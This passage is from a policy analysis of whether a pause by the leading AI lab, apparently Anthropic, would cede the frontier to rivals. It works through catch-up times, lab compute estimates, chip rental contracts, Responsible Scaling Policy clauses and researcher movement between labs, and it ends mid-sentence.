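The AI Futures Project's estimate and Gan's calibration both describe what would happen if every lab in the leading country stopped and the rival country had much less compute. If a single American firm paused, its closest rivals would be other American firms, some with a similar amount of compute, and they would all keep developing AI.

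The bottom row of Gan's table is therefore the better guide to firms. By the formula, a rival that has equal compute and does all its own research would take 3.4 months to catch up from 4.3 months behind, and about 29 days from one month behind. The 5.2 months in the earlier example depended on two assumptions that are not safe for a well-funded lab: that a third of the rival's progress came from copying, and that its research did not speed up as it bought more chips.

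Copying also matters less when the gap is small. At Gan's rate of 10.6 percent a month, a follower one month behind gets only about 11 percent of its pace from copying. It would lose that source gradually as it caught up, which would give the leader less than two extra days. Even that may be an overestimate, because the follower could keep learning from other labs that were still working and could buy access to the paused leader's existing models.

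For firms this close, the larger uncertainty is what each has ready to release. If the runner-up already has a better model in private, it needs no time to catch up and takes first place the day it releases that model.

Whether the proposed pauses would give up the lead depends on how long the lead is. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would use up about a third of a 4.3-month lead but more than the whole of a one-month lead, if it held back all progress by six weeks. It will probably use up less, because other capability work continues. The three-month stop that some critics want would be shorter than a lead of 4.3 months, or even 3.4. If CA23 is right that Anthropic will have a lead of less than a month, a three-month stop would give up first place and delay the frontier by less than a month.

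A narrow gap also limits how far the leader would fall. If it had a one-month lead and paused for two months, it would end up about a month behind, roughly as far back as its rival had been at the start.

### The chips keep arriving

A lab that pauses can keep buying chips, so it can restart with more compute than it had when it stopped. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan supposes that a lab normally gives half its compute to capability research. Compute grows fourfold in a year. A lab that starts a year late can therefore make the same progress each month as it originally would have, using an eighth of its compute instead of the usual half. This frees three eighths for safety research or customers.

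It could also go back to using half. Research would then run twice as fast after a year's pause as when it stopped, and about 19 percent faster after a three-month pause. On these assumptions, the leader makes up part of the lost time. A lab that paused for three months would reach a level it had expected in 12 months after about 13.6, a delay of 1.6 months. That helps a leader that wants to stay in front, but not anyone who wanted the full three months of delay at later and more dangerous levels.

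The paused lab needs money to keep adding chips, and that money is less certain as its products age. Its rivals are adding chips too. When the lab resumes, it progresses faster than it did just before the pause, but it gains on its rivals only if it has more compute than they do.

Countries can have that kind of advantage. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is its compute, not its research lead of a few months. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. (Gan's rule, under which speed rises with the square root of compute, gives almost the same figure.) If America used up its lead by working on safety, it could then rebuild it. At 1.9 times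 the speed, and ignoring copying, a leader that had lost a six-month lead would regain it in a little under seven months. Between two firms with similar compute, neither has this advantage, so a leader that loses its lead may not regain it.

Gan shows that a leader that slows down rather than stops can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, because copying can close the gap but can't take the follower past the leader. In the example where a third of the follower's pace comes from copying, the leader could drop to two thirds of its normal speed and stay ahead, though its lead would shrink. The less capable the follower's own research is, the more the leader can slow down. In Gan's two-country case, the leader needs to keep only 0.86 percent of its compute on capability research, compared with the usual 50 percent. At 0.5 percent, it loses the lead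 after about 20 months. Against a rival that has equal compute and copies nothing, the leader eventually loses its lead under any lasting slowdown.

Growing compute also makes a joint pause less stable. If both sides stop, the capability gap stays the same, but the longer a follower waits before secretly restarting, the more chips it will have. In Gan's main case, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so deterring a secret restart takes more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth. With the payoffs Gan chooses, that happens after 18.9 months. That date depends heavily on those payoffs, for which Gan says there is no evidence, but the shrinking catch-up time doesn't depend on them.

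### When AI does the research

The estimates so far assume a steady pace, but the pace at the leading lab seems to have changed. AP (2026), summarising an analysis by METR, reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. AI does a growing part of the work. By Anthropic's own figure from September, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026).

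Faster research can lengthen or shorten a lead, depending on who else has it. Suppose the leader alone doubles its pace, to 28 points a year, for three months and then pauses. The gap grows from 5 points to 8.5, and a follower still gaining 14 points a year needs 7.3 months to close it. When the pause begins, the calendar lag (the time since the leader was at the follower's current level) is still 4.3 months, because the follower is repeating the leader's earlier progress at the leader's earlier pace. Using that lag to estimate how long the leader could pause before being caught would give an answer three months too short.

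If the follower's pace doubles instead while the gap is still 5 points, it catches up in 2.1 months. Gan's φ factor describes a smaller speedup. A paused leader's research tools stop improving, while the follower's get better as it advances, so the follower can close the last part of the gap faster than the first. The leader may even supply those tools if it keeps selling its best model to its competitors' engineers.

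It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from AI, and whether rivals could copy it. Anthropic gave METR access to non-public data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that part of its lead consists of knowledge others could use quickly.

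### Anthropic's clause about its own lead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. One applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay development and deployment as needed to get that argument, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

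Anthropic's promise is close to the delay rule for a steady follower, because the company would hold back only while its lead lasts. But Anthropic does not define "significant" or "soon" in months, and it decides for itself what they mean. Calendar lag and catch-up time could give different answers, as in the example where one was 4.3 months and the other 7.3.

A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from Anthropic's private figures,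 but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The filing, which Zinner quotes, bases this on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress, not on current models. The day before, Anthropic had written that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem to meet the threshold by itself. So the company may be about to develop a highly capable model in the policy's sense. The commitment to delay would still require clear evidence that nobody else is close, which is hard to show when OpenAI drew level on a public index in eight days. The clause binds Anthropic when its lead is long and a pause would harm it least, so it probably doesn't bind Anthropic now.

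Another clause applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Anthropic would then match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary until it could. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but would not necessarily delay.

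The replaceability premise describes a case between these, a close race against less careful rivals, in which the policy requires no pause. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* records another justification for the change. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger burdensome measures or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to admit it.

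Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. It also set conditions for going ahead while industry-wide risk is high if the argument that others would impose the same risks anyway plays a major part in the decision. Anthropic must then publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

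## Which rival has the compute to take over

A rival a few months behind a paused leader can close the gap only if it has enough chips to do the research. AI companies rarely disclose how many they have, so Epoch AI estimates the totals for the five American labs with the most compute. It counts in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A newer chip that performs more operations per second counts as more than one H100e.

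The December 2025 estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cover research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
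| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have been first. Anthropic, which had the leading model a year later, was almost certainly well behind OpenAI.

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed several years of figures for the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert 1.9 gigawatts into a number of chips.

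Epoch thinks the 1.9-gigawatt figure most likely covers computing equipment alone, and gives a 10 percent chance that it also includes cooling and other overheads. Its median estimate, which allows for that possibility and for rounding, is 1.95 gigawatts.

An H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws 1,833. Other computing equipment adds about 14 percent, bringing the totals to 1,453 and 2,090 watts. One megawatt can therefore run 688 H100s or 478 GB200s. But each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e), so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e.

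OpenAI doesn't publish its mix of chips, so Epoch assumes the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling about three months earlier. That gives roughly three chips of the H100's generation for every two Blackwells, and an average of 945 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,950 megawatts gives 1.84 million H100e. Epoch's full model also includes some older A100 chips, which do less work per watt, and its median is 1.74 million H100e.

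Epoch checks this against OpenAI's reported cloud bill, which was $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the year-end spending rate by the price of renting a chip gives 1.64 million H100e. If the 1.9 gigawatts did include cooling, the estimate based on power would be just over a million.

The estimate for Anthropic relies on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. About half of that probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Nvidia's latest. At 865 H100e per megawatt, the total is 1.19 million H100e. But the memo implies that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, while its reported cloud bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or an expansion late in the year could explain part of the difference.

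### Why the Google and Meta ranges are so wide

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of much larger companies. Epoch has fairly good estimates of how much compute the parent companies own, but it doesn't know how much of it the labs get.

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch estimates that 3.42 million of them were installed and running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute serves Google Cloud, which rents computing to other businesses. Some of that half runs DeepMind's models, because businesses buy Gemini through Google Cloud. Epoch estimates this share at 35 percent, with a range of 20 to 61 percent. Google uses the other half itself, and Epoch estimates DeepMind's share of that at 57 percent, with a range of 40 to 81 percent. Epoch estimates that DeepMind gets about 46 percent of the running chips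 overall, or 1.58 million H100e, with a range of 32 to 67 percent, or 1.1 million to 2.3 million H100e.

Meta also uses its chips to run the recommender systems that select posts and advertisements on its social networks. These systems are large AI models too, and they support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. Epoch assigns 52 percent of Meta's 1.72 million running H100e to the frontier lab, with a range of 33 to 81 percent, and adds a small amount that Meta rents. Epoch calls this split rough.

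SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because its parent, SpaceX, has stated how many chips are in its Colossus data centres near Memphis. Epoch's documentation gives a slightly higher total than the table, 635,000, but SpaceXAI ranks fifth with either figure.

### What the labs added in 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 bill. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that this would be about four times as much computing power as a year earlier. For OpenAI, that would be equivalent to about 7 million H100 chips.

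Anthropic has been catching up. Its compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), compared with a reported $6.8 billion in all of 2025. Some of the increase reflects higher prices, because Anthropic spent $5 billion of the quarter's total on short-term capacity, which costs much more than comparable chips on long contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links this spending to the quarter's loss.

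SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, but SpaceXAI was left with about 1.1 million after SpaceX rented all of its Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic in May. SpaceX also agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month starting in October. Google needs these chips even though it probably owns more AI compute than any other company.

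### The part left for research

Total compute is a poor guide to which lab would take the lead, because a lab has to use the same chips to serve its customers. Its research share, the part of its compute that goes into making models more capable, determines how fast it advances.

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. An even split of 1.74 million H100e would give research 870,000.

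The published figures for Anthropic conflict. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) puts total spending on compute and infrastructure in those six months at only $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs, such as salaries. If the $2.4 billion is right, serving customers took 27 percent of the $8.9 billion, which leaves at most 73 percent for research. Epoch also thinks most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training.

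Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that consists mainly of shared AI research. DeepMind uses Google's own chips without paying a cloud company's profit margin, so it gets more computing per dollar than OpenAI does. Epoch takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind had the equivalent of around a million H100 chips for research.

| Lab | Total, December 2025 | Research share | Compute for research |
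|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Perhaps 60 percent or more | About 1 million |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | About 50 percent | About 0.87 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 50 to 73 percent | 0.60–0.87 million |

OpenAI had 550,000 H100e more total compute than Anthropic, but it may have had almost no advantage in research compute. DeepMind may have had more research compute than either. The Anthropic row is approximate because its upper figure comes from applying a 2026 spending split to 2025 chips.

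The share of a rival's compute that goes to research can also change during a pause. If some of the leader's customers moved to OpenAI, it would need more chips to serve them and have fewer left for research until it could rent more. That could slow its research for a few months, but the extra revenue would later pay for more chips, which could speed it up.

Outsiders could follow these shifts if labs published how they divide their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each lab log every job on its chips, classify it as capability research or something else, and have an independent auditor verify the totals. They admit that the boundary is hard to draw, and would count safety work as capability research if it also makes models more capable.

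### The leader's landlords

Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all of their chips. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. According to Epoch AI, the five largest owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Anthropic depends on two companies, Google and SpaceX, that also have frontier labs. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its big cloud suppliers might put their own needs first and could learn about its business from the computing it buys.

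Anthropic has promised its suppliers a great deal of money, on terms that differ in how easily it can leave.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Contract runs to | What happens if Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic pays the shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Anthropic pays the shortfall, and can cancel only over a serious breach by Amazon |
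| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel only over a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The Google, Amazon and Microsoft terms come from Sean's account of the prospectus. The SpaceX terms come from *Anthropic and SpaceX*, by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), which puts the rent at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything.

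Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026. Some of the later capacity may never arrive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that about $213.8 billion of an earlier $895.4 billion total depended on conditions such as a supplier's financing or could be terminated.

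*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the money behind such contracts will not let the labs slow down. But the contracts oblige Anthropic only to pay for chips, not to use them for capability research, so a pause would not increase what it owes. At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice the first year's payments, though it has other costs to meet. It could afford a three-month pause, but a pause of several years would be much harder to pay for because $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030.

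### Keeping the chips

A paused leader would still owe most of the rent on its chips, so the cheapest course would be to keep them and use them to serve more customers. Chips have been scarce enough in 2026 to push rental prices up by about 30 percent, and a lab with spare capacity could offer faster service or higher usage limits. If the leader did this, its rivals would not get those chips.

But customers might not stay for long. Most of Anthropic's business customers pay by usage, and Kahn notes that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than a sixth of what it owes in the year starting in October. If customers left once a rival had a better model, Anthropic would be paying for idle chips.

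The leader could also move its chips to safety research. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative lab, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute, serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and safety and other non-capability research rises from 4 to 11 percent. On a fleet the size of Anthropic's in December 2025, that would give non-capability research about 83,000 more H100e. Most of the freed chips would go to serving customers, which brings in money to pay the rent.

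A leader that cared more about safety than about sales could move a much larger share of its chips from capability research to safety research. It would lose no income at first, because those chips were not earning anything directly. It is less clear whether safety researchers could make good use of several hundred thousand extra chips, but Larsen and Dean's proposal does not rely on that.

### Giving the chips back

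A leader that wanted to save money would probably give up its SpaceX compute first. Cape Fear Advisors expects this because the SpaceX chips are expensive and Anthropic can end the deal on 90 days' notice. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic planned to use the SpaceX capacity mainly to serve customers. A pause would make that capacity easier to give up, because the lab could serve those customers with its idle research chips.

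SpaceX has told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily rent the returned chips to someone else, given the shortage, or use them for its own models.

Epoch's figures put an upper limit on what SpaceXAI could gain. Epoch forecasts that Colossus 2 will hold about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, and Colossus 1 holds another 280,000. Google pays SpaceX about $3,290 a month for each H100e. At that price, Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would cover about 940,000 H100e, and the $150 million a month that SpaceX charges the start-up Reflection AI would cover about 50,000.

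| SpaceX's chips, early 2027 | H100e |
|---|---|
| Colossus 1 and 2 together | 2.08 million |
| Rented to Anthropic | 0.94 million |
| Rented to Google | 0.28 million |
| Rented to Reflection AI | 0.05 million |
| Left for SpaceXAI | 0.81 million |
| SpaceXAI's total if it took back all of Anthropic's chips | 1.75 million |

The amount of compute rented to Anthropic is uncertain, because Anthropic may pay a different price from Google. The last row does not depend on that price, since SpaceXAI would get back whatever Anthropic had been renting. With 1.75 million H100e, SpaceXAI would have a little over twice its previous compute, but only about a quarter of what forecasters expect OpenAI to have by the end of 2026.

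SpaceX would also give up a lot of rent if it kept the chips for itself. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the AI business drove SpaceX's first profit as a public company. SpaceX would therefore have a strong reason to look for another tenant at $3 billion a month, which few companies except the leader's strongest rivals could afford.

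Suppose the new tenant were a lab with 7 million H100e that used half of them for research. Adding 940,000 for research would increase its research compute by 27 percent. By Gan's rule that four times the compute doubles the speed of research, the lab would work about 13 percent faster. Its catch-up time would fall from 4.3 months to 3.8, a difference of about two weeks.

Anthropic could not leave the first SpaceX agreement until around early April 2027, or the second until the end of May. Leaving then would come too late to affect a pause that started in December 2026, because a rival 4.3 months behind would have nearly caught up by April with the chips it already had.

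The notice period is also a risk for Anthropic, because SpaceX can end the agreements on the same terms whether or not Anthropic has paused. Elon Musk has said that SpaceX asked for the short term.

If Anthropic paused, it would gain nothing by giving up its Google chips, because it would still have to pay Google the shortfall. Google could probably give the idle chips to DeepMind or rent them out again. Chips returned to Amazon could reach OpenAI, which has agreed to start using Trainium. If OpenAI were the paused leader, most of its chips would go back to companies without a leading lab of their own, but Microsoft and CoreWeave already supply Anthropic and could rent it more.

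### Plenty of chips, no leading model

Meta and SpaceXAI both have enough compute to alarm anyone who judges labs by their chips. Neither has turned it into a lasting lead.

Meta trained Llama 3 405B in 2024 on 16,000 H100s, in one of the largest training runs known at the time. Late that year it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models. It used 32,000 H100s to train a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. In 2025 Meta spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI, a data company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the company's new AI lab more compute per researcher than any competitor had.

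By that December, Meta's lab had about 84 percent as much compute as Anthropic, by Epoch's median estimates. Eleven months later, Meta was still not among the top three labs. The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, since its lab may have had as few as 606,000 H100e and most of its new staff had just arrived. But Meta had enough chips to train Behemoth and still did not produce a model it was willing to release.

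SpaceXAI did best when it had fewer chips. Grok 4 narrowly took first place on the ECI in July 2025, when the company's main data centre, Colossus 1, held roughly 276,000 H100e. By mid-2026 SpaceXAI had about four times as much compute available, but Grok had fallen well behind the leaders. Its next model may do better, since some of the new chips had not yet produced a public model. Grok 5 was still in training at Colossus 2 in May, according to the prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026). But SpaceX also described the capacity it was renting to Anthropic as unused, which suggests that a lack of chips was not holding Grok back.

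Compute still matters, since the three labs with the highest compute estimates for December 2025 had the three best models a year later, though in a different order. A rival probably needs something like a million H100e to be a serious candidate, but that alone isn't enough. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the chips and have recently used them to build leading models, so they are much more likely successors to Anthropic than Meta or SpaceXAI are.

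### Room for a newcomer

Epoch estimates that chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of those were running, and the median estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million, or 38 percent. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running, and the five labs had 51 percent. Epoch concludes that the labs probably used less than half.

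On the three-month assumption, about 10 million H100e were in use elsewhere, for uses such as recommender systems, open-weight models, image and video generators, and research in biology and robotics. A newcomer could in principle outbid those users, and would need about 12 percent of their chips to match the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

A rival would have difficulty paying for 1.19 million H100 equivalents (H100e). They would cost $14 billion a year at the price Epoch estimates for long contracts in 2025, about $1.34 per H100e-hour, and $47 billion a year at the price Google pays SpaceX. Reflection AI's contract with SpaceX provides about 4 percent as much compute as Anthropic had.

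Microsoft and Amazon own enough chips to take over, and both have AI labs, though Epoch considers those labs much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. The two companies have also promised a lot of capacity to Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic gave up its Amazon chips during a long pause, Amazon could use them to build up its own lab while Anthropic kept paying for them.

None of this could happen in the few months a rival might need to catch up. The fastest recent newcomer was xAI, which started in 2023 and took about two years to reach first place, which it held only briefly. The share of compute left for other developers is also shrinking. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 percent of the world's AI compute and increase their chips fourfold each year while the world total triples. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80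 percent within five.

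## Where the leader's researchers would go

Meta and SpaceXAI have shown that a lab can have plenty of chips and still fail to hold the lead. Who leads may also depend on staff. A leader that paused would be asking many of the people who know how to build the world's best model not to build a better one.

Some of the leader's researchers joined to build AI, and they might leave for a lab that was still building it, which would speed up the successor. Others joined because they worried about safety, and they might stay, since a pause would give them more of the work they wanted, or refuse to join a company that was racing. Every frontier lab employs both kinds, so the effect of a pause depends on how many of each the leader has and how senior they are.

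### How many people, and which way they move

The available headcounts are rough and somewhat old.

| Lab | Staff | Date | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 6,000 | 2025 | Press reports |
| OpenAI | About 3,000 | Mid-2025 | A former engineer's published account |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Just under 3,000 | October 2025 | Press reports, after Meta cut about 600 jobs |
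| Anthropic | About 2,500 | Early 2026 | Amodei, in an interview |

These totals include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so each lab has fewer researchers than its total in the table. "Researcher" is also a loose term. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it for everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

The best-known figures on staff moves between AI developers come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public data such as online profiles. In 2025 it estimated that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

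SignalFire uses the same data to help its start-ups recruit, and online profiles are often out of date. A small company that is hiring fast will also gain more people from a big one than it loses, even if nobody prefers the small company. Still, the difference in size between OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily explain a ratio of eight to one. If OpenAI were the leader and paused, Anthropic would be well placed to hire its researchers, but OpenAI would probably find it harder to recruit from a paused Anthropic.

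Founders leave too, including six of SpaceXAI's twelve by February 2026. Those departures may have caused Grok's fall in the rankings or resulted from it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in 2024, left after about six months, and is now chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines. Two of Thinking Machines' founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

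Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind, and the think tank IFP refers to co-founder Demis Hassabis as its former chief executive. DeepMind's rapid releases that autumn suggest that a large lab can keep up its pace through a change of chief executive, at least for a while.

### The weekend OpenAI nearly emptied

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the president, resigned the same day, as did three senior researchers. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered to let Altman and Brockman lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

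The threat by OpenAI's employees to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman is the best evidence that a frontier lab could lose almost its whole staff at once, but the board had not ordered a pause. The employees were threatening to follow their managers and colleagues, and they also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of staff shares. Signing the letter put pressure on the board without obliging anyone to move. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman.

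A pause that the chief executive and senior researchers wanted would not set off the same revolt, because the people staff were ready to follow would be staying. A revolt would be much more likely if a board or regulator forced the pause on unwilling managers. The whole team might then move to a company with spare chips, such as Microsoft or Amazon, and turn a weak lab into a contender for first place.

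That team would have to leave its model weights and code behind. Microsoft was an unusually good destination in 2023 because it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. A team that went anywhere else would have to train a new model, which would probably take longer than the few months in which an existing rival could catch up.

Researchers who leave over safety have behaved differently, though they have often kept building AI. Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over how to develop AI safely. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice when candidates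 told them this. Amodei has an obvious motive for saying so, but SignalFire's ratios are consistent with his account.

People who turned OpenAI down for such reasons would probably be slow to join it during a pause at Anthropic. They might have fewer objections to Google DeepMind.

### What Meta's money bought

Meta's 2025 recruiting drive tested how far pay alone can move researchers. In June, Mark Zuckerberg announced eleven recruits to the company's new lab, including seven from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta's technology chief disputed how common such offers were. Amodei said many people at Anthropic had turned Meta down.

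Meta put its team together within weeks, so a rival could hire from a paused leader early enough to matter. But two researchers who had joined Meta from OpenAI went back within weeks.

Meta's hiring drive did not give it a leading model, and it did not visibly stop OpenAI, which took first place on the ECI with GPT-5 that August. OpenAI had done most of the work on GPT-5 before the departures, so any harm would have shown up later. The researchers Meta tried to hire also had frontier work already. A paused leader's researchers would have less of that work, so a rival might be able to hire them for less money.

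A paused leader could give many of its researchers other work. IFP suggests that labs slowing their riskiest research could move scarce talent to safety, new applications, or getting existing models into wider use. That would suit some engineers, but a pretraining specialist might not want to spend a year on customer software.

### The letter of July 2026

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is more recent evidence of staff opinion. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case a slowdown ever became necessary. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved a copy of the 1,134 signatures from 28 July, 267 of which were anonymous.

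| Employer | Signatures by 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |

The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Dividing the July signatures by the older headcounts gives about 21 percent of Anthropic's staff and 11 percent of OpenAI's. The true shares were probably lower, because both companies had grown since those headcounts. In November 2023, more than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return.

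The signers included people whose work a pause would stop, such as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and at least five OpenAI employees with "pretraining" in their job titles. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Joel Pobar, another signer, were among the eleven recruits Zuckerberg had announced a year earlier. So a researcher who accepted Meta's offer did not necessarily oppose slowing down.

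Signing the letter did not commit anyone to stay at a paused lab or to refuse a job at a racing one. The signers wanted industry and governments to have the option of slowing down together, and the text Clark reproduces cites the competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. A researcher could consistently sign the letter and still think their employer was wrong to pause alone. Signing also carried little risk at the two companies with the most signatures, since both endorsed the letter, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

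An earlier letter carried more risk for its signers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes nearly 1,000 staff urging the two companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to take over the work that Anthropic had refused. The signers were opposing something their own employers seemed ready to do, which is closer to the choice a researcher would face at a successor that kept racing. But objecting to an employer's policy is a much smaller step than resigning over it.

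Job advertisements could give outsiders an early sign of what labs were doing during a pause. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job openings at Anthropic and OpenAI. If OpenAI suddenly advertised many more research jobs just after Anthropic paused, that would suggest it was trying to hire Anthropic's researchers, though not that they were accepting offers.

### What a departure would be worth

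Additional researchers have to share the successor's chips, so doubling the staff would not double the speed of research. Suppose, purely for illustration, that speed rises with the square root of staff numbers, as Gan assumes it does with compute. Then
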